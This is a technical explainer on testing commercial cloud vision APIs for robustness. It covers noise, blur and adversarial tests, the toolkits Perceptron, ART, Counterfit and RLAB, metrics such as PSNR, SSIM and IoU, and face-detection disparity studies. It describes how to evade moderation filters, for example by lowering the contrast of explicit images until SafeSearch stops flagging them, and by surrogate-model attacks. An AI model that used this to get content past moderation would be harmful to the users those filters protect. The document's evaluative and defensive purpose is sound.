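# Robustness Testing of Third-Party Vision Models Through Cloud APIs: Methods, Metrics and Governance

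## Cloud vision services and what it means to test them from outside

A cloud vision service is an image model that runs on its provider's servers and that customers use by sending it images over the internet. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba sell these services. A customer uploads a photograph and receives the names of the objects in it, the position of any faces, the text on any signs, or a rating of how violent or sexually explicit the picture is. A small firm can use such a service to sort product photos or screen its users' uploads without training its own model, but nobody outside the provider gets to see the model.

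Robustness testing measures how well these answers hold up when an image is noisy, rotated, badly lit or deliberately altered to mislead the model. The provider's staff can test with full access to the model. An outside tester has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. Because outside testers must learn everything from the outputs, it helps to know how the service processes an image before it replies.

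### From upload to answer

Suppose someone photographs a lighthouse with a phone and sends the picture to Amazon Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The sending program first encodes the file in base64, which represents binary data as text so that it can travel inside a text request. Base64 preserves the file exactly, but the JPEG format discards fine detail to save space. A tester who adds faint noise to a picture and then saves it as a JPEG therefore uploads a slightly different picture from the one they made.

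Providers also limit the size of the images they accept. Google Cloud allows 20 MB for an image file but only 10 MB for the request containing it, so a file within the file limit can still exceed the request limit. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, accepts images of up to 4 MB and between 50 and 7,200 pixels a side, according to Microsoft's *QuickStart*.

The provider may then alter the picture. According to AWS's *Image specifications*, Rekognition resizes images internally to suit the particular model, and the same photograph sent at 1024×768 and at 640×480 pixels can get slightly different labels. Google's Vision API, by contrast, works from the original image and resizes only pictures of more than 75 million pixels sent for text recognition, according to Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*. Resizing matters for a test because shrinking a picture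 usually blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken or remove the noise that the tester added.

Mistakes with image orientation are easier to make. Cameras record in a JPEG file's metadata which way up the picture goes, and Rekognition uses this to turn the image upright before analysis. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, it does not do this for PNG files. A tester who converts phone photographs to PNG to avoid JPEG's losses may therefore submit some of them sideways, and measure the effect of rotation instead of the intended effect of noise.

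The image then goes to one or more models. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes services that look for forbidden content as combinations of several components. One module finds objects, another divides the image into regions, and a classifier makes the final decision, though a person may judge complicated cases. The system raises a warning when the outputs pass a threshold.

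Thresholds also determine which labels the customer sees. By default, Rekognition withholds general labels below 55% confidence and, per AWS's *ModerationLabel*, moderation labels below 50%, though customers can change both thresholds. If a label disappears when a tester adds noise to an image, its confidence may have fallen from 56% to 54% or from 98% to almost zero, but under the default setting the response to the noisy image would look the same in either case. The response for general labels includes the model's version number, which a careful tester records because the provider can replace the model between runs.

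### Three kinds of reply

For a picture like the lighthouse, AWS gives a sample response with three labels and a confidence score for each: lighthouse 98.4629, rock 79.2097 and sea 75.061. Numerical scores like these are the most informative kind of output. They don't have to add up to a fixed total. In another AWS example, the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip" each score 99.0562 for a single tulip. Some models instead return true probabilities, which sum to one across all classes, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. Li and colleagues point out that these probabilities reveal more about a model than separate scores do.

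Other services give coarse levels. SafeSearch, the explicit-content detector in Google's Vision API, rates how likely an image is to fall into each of five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a scale from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. Google Cloud has deprecated the numerical confidence field that its software library lists beside the adult rating. Microsoft's Content Safety grades each category of harm 0, 2, 4 or 6.

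The simplest reply is a label alone. Microsoft's try-out page for Content Safety adds "Accepted" or "Rejected" to the grades, based on filters the customer sets. Someone testing a social network from a user's account usually sees only whether the picture appears.

The kind of reply a service returns determines which tests are possible. With numerical scores, a tester can see confidence fall long before the label changes, and can run a search that makes a small alteration, keeps it if the score drops, and tries again. With five levels, most small alterations leave the reply unchanged, so the search has little to guide it. With labels alone, a program can detect only whether the label has changed, so it has to start with an altered image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. A test that only adds noise and counts changed answers works with any of the three.

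To compare providers, testers also have to choose how to convert each service's reply into a safe or unsafe verdict. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, of which only OpenAI's returns a plain yes or no. They counted an image as unsafe at Amazon if any moderation label came back, and at Google if any relevant category reached LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY. That rule is sensible, but Google Cloud leaves its customers to decide which levels to act on. A published failure rate therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the service, and a company that also blocks POSSIBLE would get a different rate from the same replies.

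### Robustness and its notation

Robustness is how consistently a model gives the right answer when its input is changed in specified ways. The changes have to be specified because no model can handle all of them. If a photograph is painted black, for example, there is nothing left to recognise. Consistency alone is not enough, since a service that labelled every picture "property" would be perfectly consistent.

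A few symbols make this exact.

- f is the model and f(x) its answer. In a cloud test f has to cover everything between upload and reply, including the resizing and the thresholds, because the tester cannot separate them.
- x is the unaltered image, an array of numbers from 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue of each pixel.
- T is a transformation, such as blurring or rotating, and T(x) is the image after it.
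- δ (delta) is a perturbation, a pattern of changes added pixel by pixel, which gives the altered image x + δ.
- ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The bars stand for a chosen measure of size. If the measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, ε = 4 means that no value may move by more than 4 steps out of 255.

When f(x) is correct, the service is robust at x if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every transformation T in the stated set, or if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget. One counterexample disproves robustness at x. A tester who finds none has shown only that the output did not change for the images they tried.

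Alecci and colleagues use ε more loosely, for the strength of a transformation. It is a radius for blur and a proportion of pixels for one of their types of noise, so two transformations with the same ε may not damage an image equally.

An answer usually counts as right if it agrees with a label a person gave the image. Alecci and colleagues instead compared each service's answers with its own answer on the unaltered image, the clean-output reference, because the labels in public datasets contain mistakes and do not match each provider's categories. This avoids counting a policy disagreement as a robustness failure. It also weakens the measurement, because the original answer may be wrong and the test still counts a change from it as a loss.

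The changes fall into two families. A corruption is a change such as noise, blur or fog that is not computed to fool a particular model. Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, give an example from Baidu's X-Lab in which InceptionV3, an openly available classifier, correctly classified 77% of 50,000 test photographs, but only 40% with simulated snow added. An adversarial image comes from a search or optimisation procedure designed to make a model get it wrong. The same team trained a surrogate model (a stand-in to which the tester has full access) on answers collected from the service under attack, computed perturbations against the surrogate and uploaded the altered images. They report success rates above 90% on commercial image classifiers.

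Adversarial perturbations are computed deliberately to cause errors, unlike corruptions such as snow, which can affect images sent to any model. Their success rate therefore shows what a determined attacker could do, but is a very poor guide to how often a model will fail on ordinary bad photographs. Goodman and colleagues consider corruption tests more practical because attackers can hardly ever obtain a model's parameters, though their own surrogate result considerably weakens that argument.

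### The 2017 test of Google's Vision API

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) reports an early and much-cited test of this kind, which needed no surrogate or optimisation. The test used the demonstration website where Google let visitors try its new service. Its T was impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. At density p, each colour value becomes 0 with probability p/2, 255 with probability p/2, and otherwise stays the same.

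The researchers uploaded a picture, noted the labels, then uploaded it again with noise at a density of 5%, raising the density by 5 percentage points at a time until the labels were completely different. Across 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, this happened at an average density of 14.25%, and by 35% it had happened for every image. The service labelled a teapot "Biology" at 10% and an aeroplane "Bird" at 20%. Face detection tolerated somewhat more noise, failing at an average density of 23.8% on 40 portraits.

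The figure of 14.25% is the mean of the lowest noise densities, tested in steps of 5 percentage points, at which each image failed, so many images survived more noise and many failed with less. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020), a study of how providers document vision services, cites the experiment as showing that Google's labelling fails with "as little as 10% noise", which is true of the teapot but not of the average image. The experiment took place on a single day, 7 April 2017. The three researchers judged for themselves that people could still recognise the noisy images, and they report no trial with viewers. They called their method an attack and the noisy images adversarial examples, but under the definitions above it was a corruption test, because the noise was random and only its amount depended on the service's replies.

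Hosseini and colleagues also ran the noisy images through a standard noise filter before uploading them, and the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals, which shows that the noisy images still contained the information needed to label them. Google could have recovered much of the lost accuracy by filtering its inputs, without retraining anything. Two years later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust than before but still found inconsistent labels when the images were rotated. Correcting the images before upload again restored most of the labels.

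### Two meanings of "testing service", and the people involved

Hosseini and his colleagues tested Google's service as academics at the University of Washington, with research grants from US military and science agencies. Academic research is only one kind of robustness testing. A hosted testing service is a company or platform that runs tests for clients. In the simplest case, the client owns the model, uploads it or opens access to it, and receives the findings in private. A testing toolkit is software that anyone with an account at a provider can use to test that provider's model. Perceptron, an open-source toolkit from Baidu's researchers, tests both local models and cloud services. A hosted service and a toolkit can make identical measurements, but the model's owner has requested the hosted test, whereas a provider may not know that someone is testing its model with a toolkit, and its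 terms may or may not permit it.

Besides the provider and the tester, a test matters to the paying customer, who builds an app or website on the service and often has the most to learn from the results. *Requirements of API Documentation* warns that weak robustness can "leak" into the applications that developers build, and reports that providers do a poor job of telling developers how these services change over time. A customer who checked a service carefully may therefore not know that its behaviour has changed a few months later.

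Two other groups, the people pictured in test images and the people affected by errors, have no contract with anyone. The people pictured rarely know that a test is using their images. The 2017 experiment sent 40 portraits to Google, and Alecci and colleagues sent 1,000 images from a pornography dataset to each of three companies. Microsoft promises to delete images after processing and not to train on them, which limits what happens afterwards but doesn't mean that the people pictured were asked. Those affected by errors include a user whose holiday photograph a filter blocks and a child who comes across an image that the filter let through.

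### General models behind the same interface

In 2017 the model behind a cloud vision API was typically a classifier trained for one job. By 2026 it may be a general multimodal model, which takes text and images together and can carry out many tasks. Microsoft will retire its Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028. It is steering customers who need text recognition or face detection to other specialised products, and most others to GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service that Microsoft connects to general models in its catalogue.

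OpenAI says its image moderation is now built on GPT-4o, a general model, but programmers use it much like the older services, sending an image and receiving yes-or-no flags and scores. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their moderation models for outsiders to tell what kind they run, and outsiders can't infer it from the test results either. When Alecci and colleagues applied three fixed colour changes to images that each service had flagged, OpenAI's results were less stable than Google's under all three changes and more stable than Amazon's under two.

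Customers who call a general model directly also write the question that goes with the image. The wording is then part of f, so two testers who send the same photograph with different questions are testing slightly different things. Microsoft also uses separate classifiers to screen text and images for the models it hosts. If a service describes a clean photograph but refuses a noisy version, the noise may have triggered the screening without changing the model's interpretation of the image.

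## How a testing tool connects to a service and produces a report

A testing tool automates the upload-and-compare loop of the 2017 experiment on Google's Vision API and adds the code needed to connect to a particular model. Baidu's Perceptron, from 2019, is a good example because its source code is public, including the parts that connect to commercial services. Perceptron is part of AdvBox, a larger collection of attack software. In *Advbox*, Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) compared AdvBox with four other platforms and listed it as the only one able to attack cloud services, though they were evaluating their own software.

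### Wrapper, criterion, metric and report

A wrapper is code that gives every model the same interface. Without one, the tester would have to rewrite the test for each model, because models expect different inputs. In Perceptron, models built with the software library PyTorch take pixel values from 0 to 1, some models built with Keras, another library, take values from 0 to 255, and a cloud service takes an image file sent over the internet. The wrapper accepts an array of pixel values, converts it to the form its model needs and returns the predictions. According to the project's documentation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, the developers want the same evaluation code to run on a local model or a cloud API.

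The criterion is the rule that decides, from the model's predictions, whether the model has failed. Under the simplest rule in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.classification* (2019), a model fails when its top answer differs from the reference label. A stricter rule counts a failure only if the reference label drops out of the top k answers, so with k = 10 a model can rank the reference label ninth and still pass. Two testers who apply the same noise to the same model can therefore publish quite different results if they use different criteria.

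What Perceptron's developers call a metric is really a search. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *perceptron.benchmarks* defines it as a search for the smallest change that makes the model fail. The noise metrics, for example, raise the standard deviation of the noise (its typical size) step by step until the criterion returns yes. By default Perceptron measures the size of the change by mean squared error, or MSE. If the original image has n pixel values xᵢ and the altered one has values x′ᵢ, then

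MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Raising every pixel value by 10 gives an MSE of 100 and makes the picture slightly brighter. Changing one value in a hundred by 100 gives the same MSE but covers the picture in specks.

When the search ends, Perceptron's report consists of the altered image, its distance from the original, and the number of calls the tool made to the model. The project also has a public leaderboard for its Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, but it was never finished. It has one chart for salt-and-pepper noise and one for rotation, followed by the words "Coming Soon".

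A worked example in the documentation shows how easy such a report is to misread. The program alters two pixels of a photograph, and the label predicted by VGG11, an older image classifier, changes. VGG11 had also misclassified the clean photograph, but the example uses the model's output on that photograph as the reference, so the program records a switch from one wrong label to another as a successful attack.

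For rotation, brightness and shifts in position, Perceptron can also report a range within which no change alters the model's answer. To do this, it must use steps small enough to leave nothing untested in between. *Perceptron Robustness Benchmark* warns that if the tester forgets to switch verification on, the program checks only the steps it was given and prints a range wider than the true one, which would overstate the model's robustness.

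### A cloud test, call by call

The wrapper code that Baidu (2019) published connects to a service with the tester's own account credentials. Baidu's services require an application ID, an API key and a secret key. For Google's services, the tester downloads a key file and stores its location in a setting that the wrapper reads. The wrapper stops with an error if that setting is missing. The code does not check whether the provider has agreed to a test.

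The documentation lists working connections to Baidu's image censor, Google SafeSearch and Google object detection. Baidu's censor returns class names with probabilities, among them the Chinese words for "pornographic" and "normal". SafeSearch returns its five ratings. Object detection returns the name, score and position of each object. Before each call, a helper function encodes the pixel array as an image, which alters some of the noise if the format is JPEG.

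One documented example tests SafeSearch. The program loads an explicit picture, lowers its contrast by one step, uploads it and reads the adult rating in the reply. If the rating is UNLIKELY or lower, the program stops and reports that change as the smallest that caused a failure. Otherwise it lowers the contrast again, trying up to ten levels. However, the example's heading is "Spatial Benchmarking", and the accompanying text describes a search for the smallest shift in position. Anyone who relied on the heading would misreport the contrast result as a measure of robustness to shifts in position.

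The example's definition of failure is also more lenient towards Google than the one Alecci and colleagues used. They counted a fall from LIKELY to POSSIBLE as a miss, but Perceptron's default doesn't, because POSSIBLE is still above the cut-off. Perceptron's rule also ranks UNKNOWN lowest, below VERY_UNLIKELY, so a reply from Google with no rating would count as a successful evasion.

Ten levels is far fewer than Perceptron normally tries. According to Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Safety Metrics*, the default is 10,000 levels per image for noise and blur, and 1,000 for brightness, contrast and rotation. Testing this many levels on a local model takes only computing time, but on a paid service each level requires a call. A thousand images that never failed would use ten million calls on Gaussian noise alone (random noise whose values follow a bell curve). Because the search stops at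 the first failure, more robust services need more calls and are more expensive to test.

Testers can save money by testing fewer levels, but the result is less precise. With steps of 10%, a model that breaks at 31% of the range and one that breaks at 39% get the same result. With random noise, a repeated search may also stop at a different level even if the provider has changed nothing, because two noise patterns of equal strength can affect the same picture differently.

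Some of Perceptron's methods can't run on a cloud service. The Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method, needs the model's gradient, which shows how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Perceptron can calculate the gradient for a local model, but a cloud service doesn't return it, and the cloud wrappers have no function for it. Methods that search without a gradient exist, but the documented Perceptron list for cloud testers consists of noise, blur, brightness, contrast, rotation and shifts in position.

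### When the adapter is wrong

Perceptron's published code contains another cloud wrapper, named for Google OCR (optical character recognition, which reads text in images). This wrapper calls object localisation, the same function that the object-detection wrapper uses, so for a street scene it would return "Car" or "Person" rather than the words on the signs.

Under the rule in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.detection* (2019), Google's object detector fails if a named item is missing from its reply. A tester might borrow this rule to measure how much blur Google's text reader can tolerate before it loses the word "Exit". Because "Exit" is not the name of an object, the clean image would already fail, and the report would show the text reader breaking with no blur. The tester would probably notice that. But if the word were also the name of an object, such as "bus", the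 report would present plausible object detection results as OCR results.

The OCR class is not among the supported models listed in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Summary*, so it may be unfinished work that few people ran. It still shows that a robustness figure depends on a correct adapter, because the result can describe a different product even when the model, noise and arithmetic are right.

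Another mismatch in the same code would do less harm because it produces no result. The SafeSearch criterion accepts the category "spoofed", but Google's replies use "spoof", so a tester who enters either word gets an error message. Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to find. The easiest way to guard against them is to send a few clean images with known answers through the wrapper first. If those fail, the fault is probably in the adapter or the criterion.

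### The InceptionV3 test

In their paper on public cloud security, Goodman and colleagues describe Perceptron's corruption tests and present robustness testing as a stage between coding and release in the development of a company's own software. They count 15 methods, including brightness, contrast, rotation, noise, shake, occlusion (covering part of the picture), frost, rain, fog and snow. The tool's documentation lists fewer methods and no weather effects, so it and the code seem to no longer match.

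A model that fails on an unrecognisable picture has done nothing wrong, so the team used two measures of image similarity to limit the damage. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is MSE converted to decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. A PSNR of 20 means an MSE of about 650, or a typical error of 25 steps out of 255 in each pixel value.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For a window in the original (1) and the same window in the altered image (2),

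SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c and k prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can disagree, which is a good reason to use both. Adding 20 to every pixel value gives a PSNR of 22 dB, and so does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20. But in a smooth part of a picture, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, SSIM stays at about 0.98 after the brightening and falls to about 0.4 after the noise.

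Goodman and colleagues required PSNR and SSIM to stay within "a reasonable range" but did not specify the range. This rule is hard to interpret for rotation because both measures compare pixels in the same position. A photograph rotated by 135 degrees, an angle for which the team reports results, scores badly on both measures even though people can still recognise it. The limits must have been very loose for rotation, or they did not apply to it.

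Of the seven corruption methods for which the team reported accuracy on ImageNet photographs, Gaussian blur was the most damaging, cutting InceptionV3's accuracy from 77% to 20%. Accuracy was 30% after rotation, 40% with simulated snow, 51% with simulated rain, 52% with Gaussian noise, 55% after changes in contrast and 60% after changes in brightness. The team also used six other methods, which may have been more or less damaging than these.

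Blur did the most damage while leaving the PSNR of most images above 20, probably because blurring changes pixel values a lot at edges but very little elsewhere. The average change is therefore small, even though the classifier loses the fine detail it relies on. This makes PSNR a poor guide to how hard an image is for a model, and it may not be a good guide for people either. Goodman and colleagues say that people can still judge the corrupted images correctly, but they do not describe any test with viewers.

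They also give Gaussian blur an attack success rate of 80%. That looks like 100% minus the remaining accuracy of 20%, which would include the 23% of photographs the model had already got wrong. Among photographs it originally got right, the model must have failed on at least 57 out of every 77, or 74%. The gap is small here but would be large for a weak model, which could reach a high "success rate" without any attack.

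The paper's test used fixed settings and measured the share of images a model gets right after a moderate corruption. The searches in Perceptron's documentation instead find the smallest corruption that makes the model fail on each image. A product team that knows roughly how bad its customers' photographs are will probably find the accuracy figure more useful. Measuring accuracy also takes far fewer calls, since each image needs only one per corruption.

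Perhaps the most important limitation is that the experiment ran InceptionV3 locally, so it did not use the cloud wrappers or measure any commercial service. Testing 50,000 photographs with 13 corruption methods through a commercial API would take 650,000 paid calls, even at one setting per method. As a remedy, Goodman and colleagues suggest adding the kinds of image that cause errors to the training data, but only the provider of a commercial service can do that.

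Perceptron appears to be dormant. As of March 2023, the open-source project tracker Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to Perceptron's code as 8 August 2022.

### Toolkits that followed or outlived it

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. It handles images, tables, audio and video, and its developers have maintained it much longer than Perceptron's developers maintained theirs. Pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists version 1.20.1, dated 7 July 2025, as the latest. The previous release added support for newer versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, so ART's developers are still working on image testing.

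ART connects to a remote model through a class called BlackBoxClassifier. Perceptron supplies ready-made wrappers for a few services, but ART requires the tester to write a function that takes an image and returns a prediction. The tester must also specify the image size and the number of possible classes. ART's example notebook, *classifier blackbox.ipynb*, does this for a remote model that sorts 28×28-pixel pictures into ten classes. The function converts the model's single answer into a row of ten numbers, one per class.

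A general cloud labeller is harder to fit into this design because it returns a list of labels of varying length. The tester has to reduce that list to a fixed set of classes, perhaps only "flagged" and "not flagged". Because testers write their own adapters, ART can connect to almost any service, which makes it more flexible than Perceptron. But each tester can also make their own version of the OCR mistake, in code that nobody else reads.

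Microsoft's Counterfit is a command-line tool that automates attacks on AI systems. Microsoft built it for its own "red team", the staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, and released it in May 2021. Mackie (2021) reported in *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them* that it works with any type of data and with models in the cloud, on a company's premises or on local devices. Microsoft's *Counterfit* describes the tool as an automation layer that combines several existing attack frameworks.

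That design saves work, but a tool built this way becomes outdated if nobody maintains it. ART dropped support for two older machine-learning libraries in version 1.20.0, and software built on a framework has to keep up with such changes. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed Counterfit's last code change as 4 October 2023, and Microsoft had not formally archived the project.

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, a platform from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Users choose a distortion, such as noise, blur or a change in brightness, or supply their own. The platform divides the picture into small squares and measures how much distorting each square lowers the model's probability for the correct class. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards)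 then adds distortion to some squares and removes it from others. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the picture or it reaches the limit of 3,500 queries.

The agent's reward is the shift in probability away from the correct class, divided by the amount of distortion it added, so the agent learns to cause errors with small changes. The team tested RLAB on three standard classifiers, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG-16, and reports that it needed fewer queries on average than earlier methods. The average excludes images that the agent could not get the classifier to mislabel within the budget, which makes any method that fails often look more efficient than it is.

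RLAB needs only black-box access, but it would be hard to use on most commercial image services because it needs exact probabilities for the correct class and its competitors after every step. SafeSearch's five levels are much too coarse for that. The reported query counts may also understate how many predictions RLAB needs. A 224×224 picture divided into 2×2 squares has 12,544 squares. If each needs its own prediction, one round of measurements takes more than three times the whole query budget, so the team can't have counted every prediction as a query. Sarkar and colleagues describe the measurements as inexpensive because a graphics processor handles them in parallel, but a cloud customer would have to upload each altered picture and pay for it.

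### Hosted services and proof of ownership

An open-source toolkit can't enforce an ownership check, because users could delete it. Perceptron checks only that the tester has set up Google credentials. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, BlackBoxClassifier has parameters for the prediction function, the images and the classes, but none for who owns the model. Goodman and colleagues may have had in mind developers testing their own products, but the wrappers work just as well on a rival's service, and the same lab has published attacks on several rivals.

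A hosted testing service, such as RealAI's RealSafe, Bosch's AIShield or Cisco's successor to Robust Intelligence, is in a better position to check because it runs the tests itself and can refuse a job. How much it can establish depends on how the client gives it access to the model. An API key shows only that the client has an account with the provider, as every customer does. If the client uploads a model file instead, the service knows the client has a copy, but this proves little about ownership if the model is openly available. Testing a copy does at least avoid putting load on anyone else's servers.

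A testing service could get stronger proof that a user controls a model by asking them to publish a short code at the model's internet address. Companies that offer tools to website owners often use a similar check, because only someone who controls a site can publish a code on it. A model's owner could post the code within minutes, but an ordinary customer of Google or Amazon could not. A customer with the provider's permission would need to prove it another way.

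Uploaded files are a security risk because Python's usual format for saving objects can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes such a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1, in a component that loads models for robustness evaluation in an automated pipeline. An attacker who planted a malicious model file there could run their own code on the tester's machine. A hosted service that accepts uploads therefore has to isolate every model before testing it. Calling the client's model over the internet avoids this danger, but the service may then have only an API key as evidence that the client is entitled to request the test.

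## Tests with noise, blur and simple image changes

The simplest way to test a cloud vision service is to damage a set of photographs in advance, upload each version once and count the answers that change. This requires no surrogate model and no search. The tester has to decide which kinds of damage to include and how much of each. A tester who chooses after seeing the results could make almost any service look good or bad.

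### The ImageNet-C protocol

ImageNet-C, a public benchmark for image classifiers, fixes both choices in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. Three of the types are noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (caused by light arriving as individual photons) and impulse noise, the kind that Hosseini and colleagues had used on Google's service. Four are blurs, from poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera moving quickly towards its subject (zoom blur). Four are weather effects, namely snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four are digital effects, namely changes in contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or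 squeezes small regions of the picture.

The lowest severity may do little harm, while the highest can severely degrade an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruptions within a severity level where they could, so that the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. They hoped that a fixed set of corruptions would stop researchers from picking the ones that suited their own models.

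With T for a corruption and y for the correct label, the quantity they want to estimate is

E_T [ P( f(T(x)) = y ) ]

Corruption robustness is a model's accuracy under each type of corruption, averaged over the types. Adversarial robustness is instead the lowest accuracy that any perturbation within the budget ε can cause. Ideally, the average for corruption robustness would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in real photographs, but ImageNet-C's summary score, the mean corruption error, gives all 15 types equal weight. Zoom blur therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which affects nearly every photograph online.

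Hendrycks and Dietterich tested models that they could run themselves, but the protocol also suits a black-box service. The tester prepares the images once, without feedback from the model, and can send the same files to several providers, or to the same provider a year later to see what has changed. Each file needs one call, so the tester knows the bill in advance. A thousand photographs need 76,000 calls, including the clean versions, compared with up to ten million for Perceptron's default search with Gaussian noise alone. However, the tester learns only how the service behaves at five severity levels, not the exact severity at which it fails.

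Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because they want to test how a model handles kinds of damage it has not seen before. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning and ask researchers who do train on the test set to declare it. Commercial providers have not promised to follow these rules, and the corruptions have been public since 2019. If a provider trained on them, an outside tester would see a good score and have no way of knowing that it might not extend to other kinds of damage.

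*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that corruption benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications because they assume that the model has no information about the corruption, "even if it encounters the same corruption multiple times". For example, a camera behind a dirty window produces the same blur every day, and a system built for that camera could adapt to it. The objection is weaker for a general cloud service, which receives single pictures from many unrelated customers and has to process each one as it arrives.

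### Five million face images

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, applied the protocol to commercial services on a scale few academic teams could afford. Face detection means drawing a rectangle around each face in a picture. It is the first step in face recognition, so a face the detector misses never reaches the later steps. The team took 66,662 photographs from four public datasets and made 75 damaged versions of each, giving 5,066,312 images in all. They ran every image through the face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and through three academic models, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

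*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) had already reported on the three commercial services, using a simpler measure. Both papers give the cost as $17,507.55, so that figure probably leaves out most of the work on the academic models. Amazon and Microsoft each charged about $4,270, and Google charged about $7,230. The rest went on storage, computing and tax. At those rates, testing 1,000 photographs would cost about $64 at Amazon and $108 at Google, which a small company or a student project could afford.

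The 2021 paper dates the calls to 19–29 May 2021, and the 2022 paper gives July 2021. All three providers have had more than five years to replace their models since then, so the figures should not guide a choice between them today. The test design is much less dated than the results.

### The service's own answer as the reference

None of the four datasets came with bounding boxes around the faces, and drawing them by hand on 66,662 photographs would have taken a lot of work. Dooley and colleagues instead used the clean-output reference, treating the faces that a service found in the undamaged photograph as correct. They also chose this reference because it separates the effect of the noise from the detector's original accuracy.

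In 2021 Dooley and colleagues measured errors by counting faces. If a service found three faces in the clean photograph and two in the foggy version, they recorded an error. A count can hide mistakes, because a detector that misses a real face and reports a lampshade as one still returns three. To check the method, they marked the faces by hand in 772 randomly chosen images and compared the count errors with a measure based on the rectangles around the faces. The two had a correlation of 0.91, which is good support for using counts on these images.

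The 2022 paper uses average precision, a standard measure in object detection that also takes account of where the rectangles are. It starts from the overlap between two rectangles, called intersection over union:

IoU = (area that both rectangles cover) / (area that at least one of them covers)

A detection counts as a match if its IoU with a reference rectangle reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's rectangles that match, and recall is the share of the reference rectangles that it finds. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, and the team averaged it over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a clean photograph contains one face in a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and after blurring the service returns the same square 16 pixels to the right. The IoU is 8,400/11,600, or 0.72. The detection passes the five thresholds up to 0.70 and fails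 the other five, so the image scores 0.5. The face count would not change. That count is enough for someone counting visitors, but someone cropping faces for identification also needs accurate positions.

Using a service's output on the clean photograph as the reference can also make a bad detector look stable. If the service misses a man's face in the clean photograph and in all 75 damaged versions, the counting rule gives 75 matches. This was probably rare here, because the 2021 paper reports an error rate well below 1% on clean photographs, but it would matter a lot with harder pictures.

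Where true labels exist, they are a better reference than the model's outputs on clean images. One dataset, Casual Conversations, contains videos of actors who gave their own age and gender, and the 2021 study used these labels to check Amazon's predictions. Amazon got the gender wrong for 9.1% of clean images and 21.6% of damaged ones. Using its clean-image outputs as the reference would have counted the original 9.1% as correct. The average error in age rose from 5.9 years on clean images to 8.3 years on damaged ones.

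### Whose faces the detectors lost

In the 2021 results, even the best combination of service and dataset had an average error of 7%, the share of damaged images in which the number of detected faces changed. Google did worse than Microsoft on all four datasets but made fewer errors on noisy images than either competitor. Dooley and colleagues suggest that Google may have cleaned up noisy images before analysing them. Hosseini and colleagues had tried this remedy in 2017, but nobody outside Google can confirm that Google used it.

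Both papers mainly compare groups of people, using odds ratios. If the chance of an error is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the 2021 results for Casual Conversations, errors occurred in 12.5% of damaged images from dimly lit scenes and 7.8% of those from bright ones. The odds are 0.143 and 0.085, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 2022 paper uses the odds of good performance instead, so when it compares middle-aged with older people, a ratio above 1 means the older group did worse.

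Differences by age were the most consistent. In 2022 the models did worse on the oldest group than on the middle-aged in every comparison. The gap was widest on MIAP, a Google dataset of everyday scenes, but only 981 of its photographs show people in the oldest group.

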